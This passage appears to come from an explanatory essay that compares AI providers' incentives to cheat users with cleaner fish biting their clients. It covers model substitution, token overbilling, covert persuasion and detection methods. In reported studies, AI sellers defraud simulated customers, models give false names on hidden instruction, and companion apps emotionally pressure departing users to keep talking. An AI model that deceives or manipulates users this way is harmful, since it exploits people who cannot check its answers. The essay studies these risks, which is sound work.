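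Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, use a version with numbers. A cure is worth 10, the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and half of all customers have the major problem. Sellers compete on price and care only about profit. The theory then predicts the following:

| Condition | Price paid | What the seller does | Customer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
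|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 3 for cheap, 7 for expensive | Gives the right treatment | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | 5 | Cures every problem but bills every treatment as the expensive one | 5 | 1 |

Under verifiability, equal profit margins keep the seller honest. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one. If the expensive treatment were priced at 8, the seller would earn 2 on it and would give it to every customer. Customers who understand this avoid sellers with unequal margins. Under liability, sellers still overcharge, but customers expect it, and the price is in effect a flat fee for a cure.

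### Which conditions hold for an assistant

Users mostly can't verify what they were given. They see the answer, but not which model wrote it, how much computing it took, or whether a sponsor influenced it. The developer's margins aren't equal either, since a flat monthly fee makes it more profitable to do too little work (undertreatment) and charging by the amount of text makes it more profitable to do too much (overtreatment). A developer could equalise the margins by charging for each job its computing cost plus a fixed sum, but customers would need to be able to check that cost.

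Liability can work where failure is obvious, as when an agent writes software that has to pass certain tests, but it is much harder to apply to advice. If a tenant signs a bad lease after consulting an assistant, a court would have to decide what a good answer would have been and whether the tenant would have followed it.

The other two conditions also fail. Users are not committed to the assistant that diagnoses their problem, because they can ask another one within a minute. In the theory, this freedom can be wasteful because customers pay for repeated diagnoses, but a second AI answer costs so little that the freedom probably helps users. Users also differ from one another, which is more worrying. In some models of credence goods, sellers treat one group of customers properly and give another group the same treatment whatever its problem. An assistant can often infer from a conversation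 how much the user knows, so a provider could cheat mainly the people who are least likely to notice.

Customers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model at least discover when a problem persists. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) also describe a second type of credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. Buyers of organic food, for example, know what they want but can't observe whether they got it. Many of an assistant's answers are like this. Someone who gets a wrong date or a biased summary may be satisfied because they can't tell that anything is wrong.

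In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human ratings made its wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them. More recent work suggests that users may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought that an AI's position was fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing is one way to expose a weak answer, so users who don't argue lose a chance to notice that the answer is weak.

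An AI agent sent to detect cheating on a user's behalf may fail to do so. Erlei and Meub tested something close to this by having GPT-5.1 play all four sellers and all four customers in their market. They ran 50 single-round markets under each set of rules, and 15 markets of 16 rounds. Sellers with no instructions about their goals tried to defraud customers when they could, and kept doing so over repeated rounds. The AI customers looked for low prices and ignored margins. As a result, verifiability did no better than having no rule, and letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had only small and mixed effects on honesty.

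Fraud almost disappeared when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain. Liability also worked for getting buyers' problems fixed. But in an earlier simulation of markets with liability, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), AI sellers always overcharged unless they were told to dislike inequality, and most prices were close to the monopoly price of 8 instead of the predicted 5. These agents were playing an abstract game, and a better model told to compare margins might do better. Still, an AI buyer doesn't automatically notice cheating the way a client fish does when it jolts at a cleaner's bite.

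### Cheaper models behind the same name

Businesses and researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests and receive text. The text doesn't prove which model wrote it, so a provider can charge for one model and run a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well a customer could detect a provider substituting a cheaper model, though they did not accuse any provider of doing so. One such substitute is a quantised model, a copy that stores its numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. Classifiers trained by earlier researchers could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

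Asking the model for its name is no more useful. At best, the models named the model family they belonged to, and they usually gave a false name when a hidden instruction told them to. A statistical test that compares many answers from the provider with answers from the real model did better on larger models. But a provider could defeat it by sending only one request in five to the substitute.

Customers may lose little from a substitution this subtle. On a broad test of knowledge, one of the larger models scored 78.2% and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. The difference is like a bite too small to make a fish jolt. However, Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation can also affect a model's safety.

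Some customers appear to have lost much more. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 connections from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official connection, but only about 37% through the resellers.

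A fall that large is obvious to anyone who asks hundreds of questions with known answers, but someone who asks one question sees only one plausible reply. The victims were unusually expert, though Zhang and colleagues didn't establish that any particular paper had used the wrong model. Noticing might not have helped much, because 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four have since closed.

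None of this shows that the developers themselves swap models. The resellers had little reputation to lose, so their behavior is weak evidence of how companies that hope to keep customers for years would act.

### Bills that nobody can check

Customers who pay by the amount of text usually pay per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could instead report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the customer would see the same word.

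One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. They wrote a simple program that splits some tokens further, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. With one small model, the program raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a very wide range of tokens, and by 0.28% when the range was narrower. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program.

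This shows that providers have the incentive and the means to over-report tokens, but it doesn't show that any of them does. Competition could make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price 20% below its rival's, report 25% more tokens and collect the same amount per answer. Customers who compared advertised prices would then switch from the honest provider to the dishonest one.

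Charging by the character stops a provider from gaining by misreporting how it split the text into tokens, because the customer can count the characters. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on the characters in the text remove the incentive to misreport. A provider could set the price per character to keep its average margin the same. But it would still earn more from a padded answer, and customers can't count the characters in reasoning that the provider hides.

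### Persuasion that nobody asked for

An assistant could also use a conversation to change a user's mind for someone else's benefit. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

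Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In other experiments on open persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information faster.

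The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one had a whole conversation for it, so the comparison doesn't tell us how much concealment itself weakens an argument. It does suggest that the kind of political persuasion that is hardest to notice is also fairly weak in ordinary use. The comparison is better evidence than the lack of known cases, because we might not know of any cases even if covert persuasion worked well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes that lack as a sign that AI's success in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

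This reassurance does not extend to sponsored recommendations. The chatbot had to argue against political views that people often hold for years. Someone who asks which laptop to buy may have no view yet and may act on the answer that afternoon, so the sponsor only needs its product to be at the top of the list.

### Substitutes for the jolt

Users can't feel most of this, but one way to detect it is to ask questions to which they already know the answers. This would have exposed the resellers that failed two thirds of the medical questions. It would miss most quantised models, whose scores are too close to the originals', and it can fail completely if the provider recognises the questions. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could spot questions from well-known tests, send those to the real model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. Private questions from the user's own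 work are safer, especially when mixed in with ordinary requests. They also have to cover the subject on which the assistant cheats, because questions about chemistry won't expose an assistant that cheats only by steering people towards certain hotels.

A cleverer test uses questions that have no right answer. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to check whether a reseller is providing the model it claims to. The test repeats five such questions, for a total of 250 queries, and compares the reseller's answers with those from the official connection. In trials with 16 models, it usually detected a complete swap, and a check cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced.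 A reseller could still recognise the questions, and a harmless change of settings could set off a false alarm.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces another tool, which is less prone to false alarms from small changes. The tool flagged a different model in 78% of tests and a slight change in the randomness of answers in only 8%. It also flagged a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort in 61% of tests, but in that case its estimate of how much had been substituted was much lower.

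A larger limitation of all these fingerprints is that they compare a reseller with the developer's own service, so they can't reveal cheating by the developer. If a developer makes its official model less thorough or trains it to favour a sponsor, the fingerprint of the worse model becomes the standard. Users could keep old fingerprints and look for changes, but a change could equally be an improvement.

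Users can also put the same question to a model from another company. This should catch sponsored steering well, because a rival usually has no reason to favour the same sponsor. It is less good at catching honest mistakes, because both models may make the same ones. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit of 18 models from six families, which found hidden dependencies among them, caused by shared training data and by training one model on another's output.

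If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the second will be right on nine out of ten questions that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of questions, so the second model is right on fewer than half of the first one's mistakes. And when the two disagree, a user who couldn't judge one answer still has to decide which model is right.

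The remaining option is to show users evidence of the work, as a mechanic does by handing over the old part. An itemised record could list the model that ran, the sources it read, the steps an agent took, and any payment connected with the answer. Users could then catch a provider that billed for work it hadn't done, and would know to look elsewhere if they saw a payment listed. But they would need some skill to tell from a list of 20 steps that five would have been enough. And because the provider writes the record, it could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

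Some chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which program and model they ran. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced text output by less than 3%. Customers then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to use the chips. The certificate would expose a swapped model, but it would not reveal that a sponsor had shaped the model's training, because the model would still be the one advertised. An outside auditor, rather than a user, would have to look for that influence in the developer's contracts and training data.

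## Leaving for a competitor

A visitor client that feels a bite can swim off and go to another cleaner next time, which biologists call partner switching. The cleaner loses the rest of the current visit and perhaps the client's later visits.

The main field evidence is a 2002 study in which Bshary and Schäffer followed long-nosed parrotfish one at a time, for up to two hours each, on Egyptian reefs. According to Bshary and Noë, parrotfish returned to the same cleaner's station for their next inspection 65% of the time if the last visit had ended peacefully, but only about 10% of the time if the cleaner had bitten them.

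Some of that drop may have another cause. Clients with few parasites jolt more, and they may wait longer before their next cleaning, by which time they could be closer to a different station. But parrotfish also switched when a cleaner ignored them in favour of another client. Among 13 parrotfish, the median chance of returning was 60% after an inspection and zero after being ignored.

Cleaners put visitors first, treating them as customers who won't wait. Bshary and Noë report that cleaners left a resident for a visitor 51 times and a visitor for a resident once. When a resident and a visitor sought cleaning at the same time, the cleaner served the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. Visitors are usually larger and so carry more food, but cleaners chose the visitor even when it was smaller.

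A plate experiment supports the same explanation. Cleaners chose between two plates with equal amounts of food. One plate stayed available even if the cleaner fed from the other first, but the temporary plate disappeared if the cleaner didn't choose it first. Within 20 trials, the typical cleaner was going to the temporary plate first about 80% of the time.

Leaving is less useful to a fish that travels in a group. Two client species sometimes visit cleaners alone and sometimes in large schools. Lone fish jolted about five times per 100 seconds of cleaning, and fish in schools about 20 times. Bshary and Noë suggest that a bitten fish stays because its school stays. A school also brings the cleaner many clients at once, which might by itself encourage cheating.

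### Lessons from a plate that leaves

In the plate experiment described earlier, Bshary and Grutter tested three groups of eight cleaners. When a fish ate prawn, its plate fled, chased it or did nothing, depending on the group. Even the fish with the weakest preference for prawn took 15 pieces of it among its first 21 items. A fish that ate only prawn would never have learned that flakes were safe, so the first three of the six training sessions offered twelve flake items and two prawn items. The last three offered seven of each.

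In the final test, prawn made up all of the first seven items eaten by the fish whose plate had never reacted, up from 92% before the lessons. Of the eight fish whose plate had fled, seven ate less prawn than before and one did not change. A change this consistent would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. All eight fish whose plate had chased them ate less prawn, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

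The difference between those two percentages comes from a single fish, so it isn't evidence that chasing works better. The experiment compared each group's behaviour with that group's earlier behaviour and did not directly compare fleeing with chasing.

The cleaners learned quickly. Bshary and Grutter contrast them with primates in a similar task, where an animal points at one of two piles of food and receives the other. Most primate species tested keep pointing at the larger pile and so get the smaller one.

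The experiment shows that cleaners eat less of the food they prefer when eating it ends the meal. It doesn't fully reproduce partner switching, because the plate never went to a rival. The cleaner also had no other client while the plate was away, whereas on a busy reef another may arrive within seconds.

### A model of leaving

A cleaner loses less when a client leaves if it can replace that client quickly. *From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) modelled a single visit that the client can end. *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2008) added the time each fish needs to find a new partner.

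If the cleaner does not cheat, both fish gain

b(t) = 1 − e^(−t/k)

from a visit of length t. The benefit rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1 as the parasites run out. The parameter k sets how slowly this happens, so a client with many parasites has a high k. If the cleaner cheats at a rate x, the client loses xt and the cleaner gains a further cxt. The parameter c is the temptation to cheat, or how much the cleaner gains for each unit of harm.

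The client should leave once another moment with this cleaner is worth less than its average gain from going elsewhere. If that average is w, it leaves when

(1/k)e^(−t/k) − x = w.

The cleaner's success is its total gain from a visit divided by the combined time it spends on the visit and on finding the next client.

In the full model, search times and w depend on how many cleaners and clients there are and how many are busy. The equations have no exact solution, so Johnstone and Bshary solved them numerically. A simplified case shows how they work. Let k and c both be 1 and fix w at 0.2. The client then leaves at t = −ln(0.2 + x), with these results:

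| Rate of cheating, x | Length of visit | Client's gain from the visit | Cleaner's gain per unit of time if a new client takes 0.2 to find | Cleaner's gain per unit of time if a new client takes 5 to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.121 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.089 |

When new clients arrive quickly, the cleaner does best by cheating at a rate of about 0.47 and accepting short visits. When new clients are hard to find, its best cheating rate falls to about 0.15, which is much better for the client but still not honest service.

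Honesty is the cleaner's best choice in this example only if the client also has better alternatives. Suppose w rises to 0.5 and a new client still takes 5 to find. An honest cleaner now earns 0.088, while one that cheats at a rate of 0.2 earns 0.069. Even a little cheating now lowers the cleaner's earnings, because the client would leave sooner than the cleaner would like even without being cheated.

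The full model gives similar results. Cheating increases gradually as clients become more plentiful relative to cleaners. If clients are scarcer than cleaners and the temptation is small enough, cheating disappears.

Oddly, the model also predicts that when cleaners are scarce, they do best to harm clients even if they gain nothing directly from it (c = 0). With so many clients waiting, a cleaner wants to move on before its current client does, and harming the client makes it leave.

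So far the client has been free to leave at any time. Johnstone and Bshary also let the cleaner prolong the visit, for example by pursuing the client. The parameter s measures this power from 0 to 1. The visit continues until the client's net loss from staying a moment longer reaches s/(1 − s) times the cleaner's net gain from that moment. If s is 0, the client leaves at the moment that is best for it. If s is 0.2, it stays until that loss is a quarter of the cleaner's gain, and if s is 0.5, until the two are equal.

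Cheating rises with s. Above a certain value of s, the client ends up worse off than if it had never been cleaned, so the partnership has become parasitism. Above a second, higher value, the client can't escape at all, and nothing in the model limits the cheating.

### What competition buys a client

The model predicts that a client with more cleaners to choose from will be cheated less. Comparing species is a poor way to test this, because visitors and residents differ in size and habits. Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, avoided the problem by studying one species, the ornate butterflyfish, in the lagoon at Moorea. Pairs of these fish defend territories that contain zero to four cleaning stations.

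Observers followed fish in 32 territories for a total of 43 hours. Fish with access to several cleaning stations used more than one, and a typical fish returned to the same station for its next inspection 57% of the time. Adam compared how cleaners treated 15 fish of similar length, so that size would not distort the results. Eight had access to several stations and seven to only one. Cleaners inspected the fish with several stations for longer at a time, and were less likely to break off the inspection, than they did with the fish that had one.

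But cleaners did not cheat them measurably less often. A sample of only 15 fish could easily have missed a modest difference, although it was large enough to show the differences in attention. Butterflyfish also did not clearly switch after being cheated, but only six of them provided data on this. More often they chased the cleaner, even when they had somewhere else to go.

This fits the earlier finding that visitors and residents of similar size jolt at similar rates. There is good evidence that competition gets a client served sooner and for longer, but weak evidence that it gets the client fewer bites, at least in comparisons of clients with and without a choice of cleaner.

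### Removing half the cleaners

The model also predicts that cleaners will cheat more when they become scarce. *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2022) reports the removal experiment mentioned earlier, in which the researchers took 31 of about 65 cleaners from a reef at Lizard Island. They filmed 23 of the remaining cleaners before the removal and again a month later, along with 22 cleaners on an undisturbed reef 135 metres away.

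The remaining cleaners had about 24 more interactions with large clients per half hour than before, though the difference from the undisturbed reef fell just short of statistical significance. Jolt rates did not change significantly.

How much this counts against the model depends on how large an increase the experiment could have missed. For large clients, the results are compatible with a difference between the two reefs of up to about 1.3 jolts per 100 seconds in either direction. A typical client in the Egyptian observations jolted about five times per 100 seconds, so a doubling of cheating is very unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out an increase of a quarter. For small clients, the uncertainty is about twice as large. Also, only one reef had fewer cleaners, so anything else that happened there that month could have affected the outcome.

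The most likely explanation is that clients arrived with more parasites, which made them more tolerant but also filled the cleaners up sooner. The 2008 model leaves this out because every visit in it starts with the same potential benefit.

Triki and colleagues show mathematically that these effects can raise cheating, lower it or leave it unchanged. Cheating tends to rise if clients with many parasites become more tolerant of bites, and to fall if they remain cautious. They did not measure parasites, because that would have meant killing many fish. But a parallel study found signs that resident clients that had lost their local cleaner were losing more blood to parasites.

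A shortage of cleaners clearly harms clients, since they get less cleaning. It doesn't reliably make each visit less honest.

### The cleaner that roams

The bicolor cleaner wrasse (*Labroides bicolor*), a close relative of the bluestreak, roams over a large area instead of keeping a fixed station, and often approaches clients itself. Clients therefore can't easily avoid a cleaner that has bitten them, or find one that served them well. Johnstone and Bshary recommended this species for testing their model, because with bluestreaks it is hard to separate the effect of ending a visit from the effects of chasing and switching.

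In *Roving and Service Quality in the Cleaner Wrasse Labroides bicolor*, Oates, Manica and Bshary watched seven bicolor and ten bluestreak cleaners at Moorea for four hours each and recorded their positions every five seconds. The bicolors had much larger ranges. Across both species, the larger a cleaner's range, the more often its clients jolted.

After Oates and colleagues accounted for range size, the cleaner's species made no significant difference. This suggests that roaming matters more than anything else that distinguishes bicolors from bluestreaks. Roaming might encourage cheating for at least two reasons. A roaming cleaner is less likely to meet the same client again soon, so it has less to lose by cheating that client. Bicolors with larger ranges also started more of their own interactions, which gives clients less control over whether a visit happens. The study had 17 cleaners,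 too few to separate these two explanations.

Bicolor cleaners also use the core of their range more than the rest, and they are more likely to meet the same client again soon there. Oates and Manica used this difference in *The shadow of the future* to test whether the prospect of another meeting improves service. According to Pessina and colleagues' summary, bicolors cheat less in the core. This is more convincing than a comparison between different cleaners, because the same fish behaved differently in different places. It supports the idea that the prospect of losing future visits, as well as the current one, restrains a cleaner.

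### Why the neediest clients lose most

As described earlier, bluestreaks cheat less as a visit goes on and the client has less reason to stay. Pessina and colleagues found the same pattern in bicolor cleaners. In videos from Moorea, the wait between a bicolor client's first and second jolts was about 88% longer than the wait before the first. In tanks, 12 cleaners of each species fed from plates that had a 50% chance of disappearing after each piece of prawn. Both species ate more flakes before their second piece of prawn than before their first. Bluestreaks ate still more before their third, but bicolors did not.

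Bicolors cheat less as a visit goes on, even though they often won't meet the same client again soon and so have little to lose near the end. People playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, tend to defect as the last round approaches. The bicolors' behavior suggests that a client's ability to leave mid-visit is enough to make cheating fall during the visit. The prospect of future visits seems to affect how much a cleaner cheats overall.

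In the model by Pessina and colleagues, the cleaner can't see how much a client needs cleaning, so every client faces the same level of cheating at a given moment. Clients in greater need stay longer and lose more in total. For example, suppose a cleaner cheats at a rate of 0.3 at the start and that this rate falls steadily to zero by time 1. A client with a need of 0.25 does best to stay away. One with a need of 0.5 stays until 0.29 and loses 0.07 to cheating. One with a need of 0.9 stays until 0.86 and loses 0.15, twice as much. It still benefits more than the others, because it had the most parasites to remove. (The cheating schedule here is invented for illustration.)

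The cleaner also does best to start by cheating more than clients with little need will accept. It loses those clients but takes more from the needy ones. However, heavily infested clients aren't necessarily bitten at a higher rate. In experiments, clients with more parasites jolted less often. The model leaves out the food a cleaner gets from parasites, which gives the cleaner a reason to treat infested clients better.

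### Switching assistants

For an AI assistant's user, the equivalent of w is what they would get from a rival, minus the trouble of switching. Free rivals should make w high, and someone who just wants a recipe can switch to one in seconds.

Lost customers may also hurt a developer more than lost clients hurt a cleaner. A cleaner serves roughly one client at a time, so losing one matters little if another is waiting. A developer serves millions of people at once, so a new subscriber would usually have joined even if another hadn't left. Departures therefore hurt even a fast-growing company, although its growth may hide them.

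This changes when computing power is scarce. A departing user then frees capacity for someone else, which puts the developer in much the same position as the cleaner. A heavy user on a flat monthly plan can even cost more to serve than the subscription brings in, so a developer might gain by giving that person slow or careless answers until they leave. This matches the model's odd result, in which a busy cleaner harms a client it wants to leave.

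Many users also can't switch as easily as the free window suggests. An assistant that has stored months of notes about someone's job, health and writing style is more useful to them than a new one. Suppose teaching these things to a rival would take $60 worth of a user's time, and the user expects to use an assistant for another year. They would do better to stay unless the rival's service was worth over $5 a month more to them.

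Leaving tends to get harder over time as the assistant's notes accumulate. A client fish needs its cleaner less as a visit goes on, and the cleaner cheats less. A user may instead come to need an assistant more, and by the same logic a developer could get away with more cheating the longer the user stays. Long-standing users who have told an assistant the most about themselves would be the most exposed. Researchers could test this by comparing the advice that old and new accounts get on the same questions.

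Workplace contracts make leaving even harder. An employee who finds the company's assistant evasive usually can't cancel it, and the manager who can may never see the bad answers. The employee is like a fish that can't leave without its school. But if enough employees complain, the company can cancel, and the provider then loses thousands of users at once instead of a single subscriber.

Portability rules are meant to lower these barriers. Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many cases, to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in machine-readable form and to pass it to another company. This should cover what a user typed into an assistant. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities excludes what a company has inferred about a person, so the right may not cover some of the assistant's own notes, which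 can be what the user would miss most. The rival also has no duty to accept the data. For businesses, the EU's Data Act bars cloud providers from requiring more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch.

Competition may do more than regulation to make switching assistants easier, because developers want to win users from competitors. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced a way for people to import what another assistant had remembered about them. But developers have much less reason to help their own users leave.

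A person can also avoid most of the difficulty of switching by regularly using several assistants. They can then take one kind of question, such as medical questions, to a different assistant without closing an account. This keeps w high and lets them compare answers. But it gives the developer a weaker signal, because the developer can't easily tell a user who has stopped trusting the assistant's medical advice from one who has been healthy lately.

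Butterflyfish with a choice of cleaners got more attention but weren't clearly cheated less, although they could feel every bite. Assistants may likewise compete mainly on speed, price and usage limits, which users notice at once. Competition on honesty should be weaker where users can't judge the answers.

### Why users have left

Partner switching can keep developers honest only if dishonesty is one of the reasons people leave. In the best-known cases from 2025 and early 2026, people left or threatened to leave for other reasons.

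The largest surge had a political cause. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense, after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. TechCrunch reported estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day, and that downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose sharply. A percentage increase doesn't show how many people left or whether they later returned, and removing an app is not the same as cancelling a subscription. But the surge does show that many users can leave quickly when they care enough. They objected to the company's conduct, which they could read about in the news without having to detect anything in their own conversations.

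Users' threats to leave can work against honesty. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for warmth and flattery, with GPT-5. Many users protested, some said they would cancel, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Users had several reasons for preferring the old model, including how well it suited their work, but their threats to leave helped preserve a model that many people considered too flattering.

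Few business customers seem to change AI suppliers. In a July 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11% of respondents had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The firm reported that performance was the main reason for changing. Better performance can include fewer false answers, but a company that switches because a rival's model writes better code is not punishing its old supplier for cheating. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its respondents were companies building products with AI, so the figures may not hold for ordinary users.

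Dishonesty may still drive people away. Someone who stops using an assistant after a bad answer doesn't make the news and might give no reason when cancelling. Developers could find out more by asking a random sample of departing users to point to the conversation that put them off, then checking whether the assistant had misled them. Otherwise, a developer may learn that a version loses users but not what to fix. The cleaners in the plate experiment could learn what to avoid much more easily, because the experimenters removed the plate as soon as a fish ate the prawn.

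### Apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and some try to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. The apps responded to more than a third of them with emotional pressure. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

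These tactics are an example of a value of s above zero in an assistant, because the app makes it harder for users to leave after they have decided to end the conversation. One of the six apps, which is designed to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so companion apps don't inevitably use them.

The tactics also prolong conversations. In experiments with US adults, De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot respond to goodbyes either neutrally or with one of the tactics. The most effective tactic produced up to 14 times as many further messages as a neutral reply. Some participants stayed out of curiosity and others stayed to object, rather than because they were enjoying themselves.

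The value of s is probably still small for most people. A user can close the app at any time, and if the usual number of messages is very small, even 14 times as many may take only a minute or two. But s could be much larger for someone who is lonely or feels responsible for the companion's feelings. The average doesn't show this difference, and in the model the harm grows quickly once s is high.

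The tactics may also harm the app that uses them, an effect the model leaves out. In another of the experiments, people who saw manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. These were stated intentions, though, and people don't always act on them. In the model, s determines only how long the client stays, and the client does not remember how the visit ended. Real users do remember, so an app that prolongs a visit may lose the user later.

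Which effect prevails depends partly on what the developer measures. If the developer compares two versions for only a week, it will count the extra messages but miss most of the later departures. It might then release the clingier version because the results look better, even if that version loses money over a year. Following both groups of users for several months would give the developer a better chance of noticing the departures.

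A companion's hints about what the user would miss by leaving are more worrying than open pleading, because they were the most effective at prolonging conversations and they provoke less resentment. A parrotfish would know it wanted to leave if a cleaner tried to hold it back, but a user who stays to see what the companion was about to reveal may not feel held back at all.

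## Punishment by the one who was cheated

A resident client has no other cleaner to go to, and when its cleaner bites, it often chases the cleaner. Biologists call this punishment, as Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker defined the word in 1995. The punisher accepts a loss now to inflict one on the cheat, and it gains overall only if the cheat treats it better later. A chase uses the client's energy and interrupts its cleaning, while the cleaner loses feeding time and has to flee.

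A parrotfish that swims away from a cheating cleaner immediately stops losing mucus, so leaving can benefit it even if no cleaner learns anything. Some penalties also save resources for whoever imposes them. Soybean plants feed bacteria in their root nodules in return for nitrogen. When researchers prevented the bacteria in some nodules from supplying any, the plants cut the oxygen supply to those nodules, and the bacteria there multiplied less. A plant that stops supporting a useless nodule keeps the resources it would have used there, whether or not the bacteria ever improve.

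Punishment requires more of both sides. The client and the cleaner must meet again, or the client gets no return on the effort of chasing the cleaner. The cleaner must also learn from the chase and associate it with that client or that place. Otherwise the client that did the chasing benefits no more than any other fish on the reef.

### Residents that chase

Cleaners and residents share a small patch of reef, so they meet repeatedly. In 2002, Sabine Tebbich, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether cleaners recognise their clients. They offered each cleaner a familiar surgeonfish and an unfamiliar one of the same species, and the cleaners spent more time near the familiar fish during the first two minutes. The surgeonfish showed no clear preference between a familiar cleaner and an unfamiliar one, but clients may not need to recognise a cleaner that they can always find at the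 same station. The experiment did not test whether cleaners can remember which of many clients chased them an hour ago, which is much harder than choosing between two fish.

Bshary and Bshary, in *Interactions Between Sabre-Tooth Blennies and Their Reef Fish Victims*, cite earlier work showing that a cleaner serves a client better after that client has chased it. Observations alone would leave doubt about whether the chase caused the improvement, because an unusually bad visit tends to be followed by a better one anyway. In the 2005 experiment, all eight cleaners ate less prawn after the plates chased them, which removes much of that doubt. But a chased cleaner might improve its service to every client or only to the one that chased it. When Bshary and Bshary wrote in 2010, nobody had tested whether other clients benefit.

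Resident fish sometimes chase a cleaner that has not yet bitten them. In a field experiment in Egypt, a researcher caught 22 cleaners, returned 12 to their own reefs and released ten on reefs that had been without a cleaner for at least three weeks. In the first 15 minutes, residents chased or fled from each newcomer between 5 and 34 times. Most of these incidents were chases with no visible cause. Residents did not react this way to the cleaners returned home, or to 12 wrasses of other species moved in the same way, except for one that entered another fish's coral. The residents were therefore not simply hostile to strangers.

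Two hours later, residents jolted less often with the newcomers than with the cleaners that had gone home, and the difference persisted the next day. Visitors never chased the newcomers, and their treatment did not improve significantly. Being chased by residents seems to have worked as a warning. Alternatively, newcomers may treat residents well without being chased, because they will depend on them from then on. Testing between these explanations would require preventing some residents from chasing.

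### Clients that could eat the cleaner

Predators hardly ever need to chase a cleaner. In the same experiment, predators jolted too rarely for statistical analysis, and cleaners ignored a predator only once in 149 cases. Cleaners fled from predators seven times, six after the move to a new reef. This suggests that cleaners know the danger and are more wary of predators they have not met.

Eating a cheat isn't punishment in the strict sense, because the predator gets an immediate meal and the dead cleaner can't learn from it. The threat can only work in advance, through a caution that cleaners inherit or acquire from narrow escapes. This is hard to study because predators seldom carry out a threat that works, so an observer sees only the absence of bites. Taste may also play a part, since the snappers are predators and cleaners liked their mucus less than parrotfish mucus.

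### A biter that offers nothing in return

Sabre-tooth blennies are small reef fish that creep up on other fish from behind and bite off skin, scales and mucus. They eat nothing else and provide no service. Chasing a blenny therefore can't make it a better partner, but it might make the blenny bite a different fish instead.

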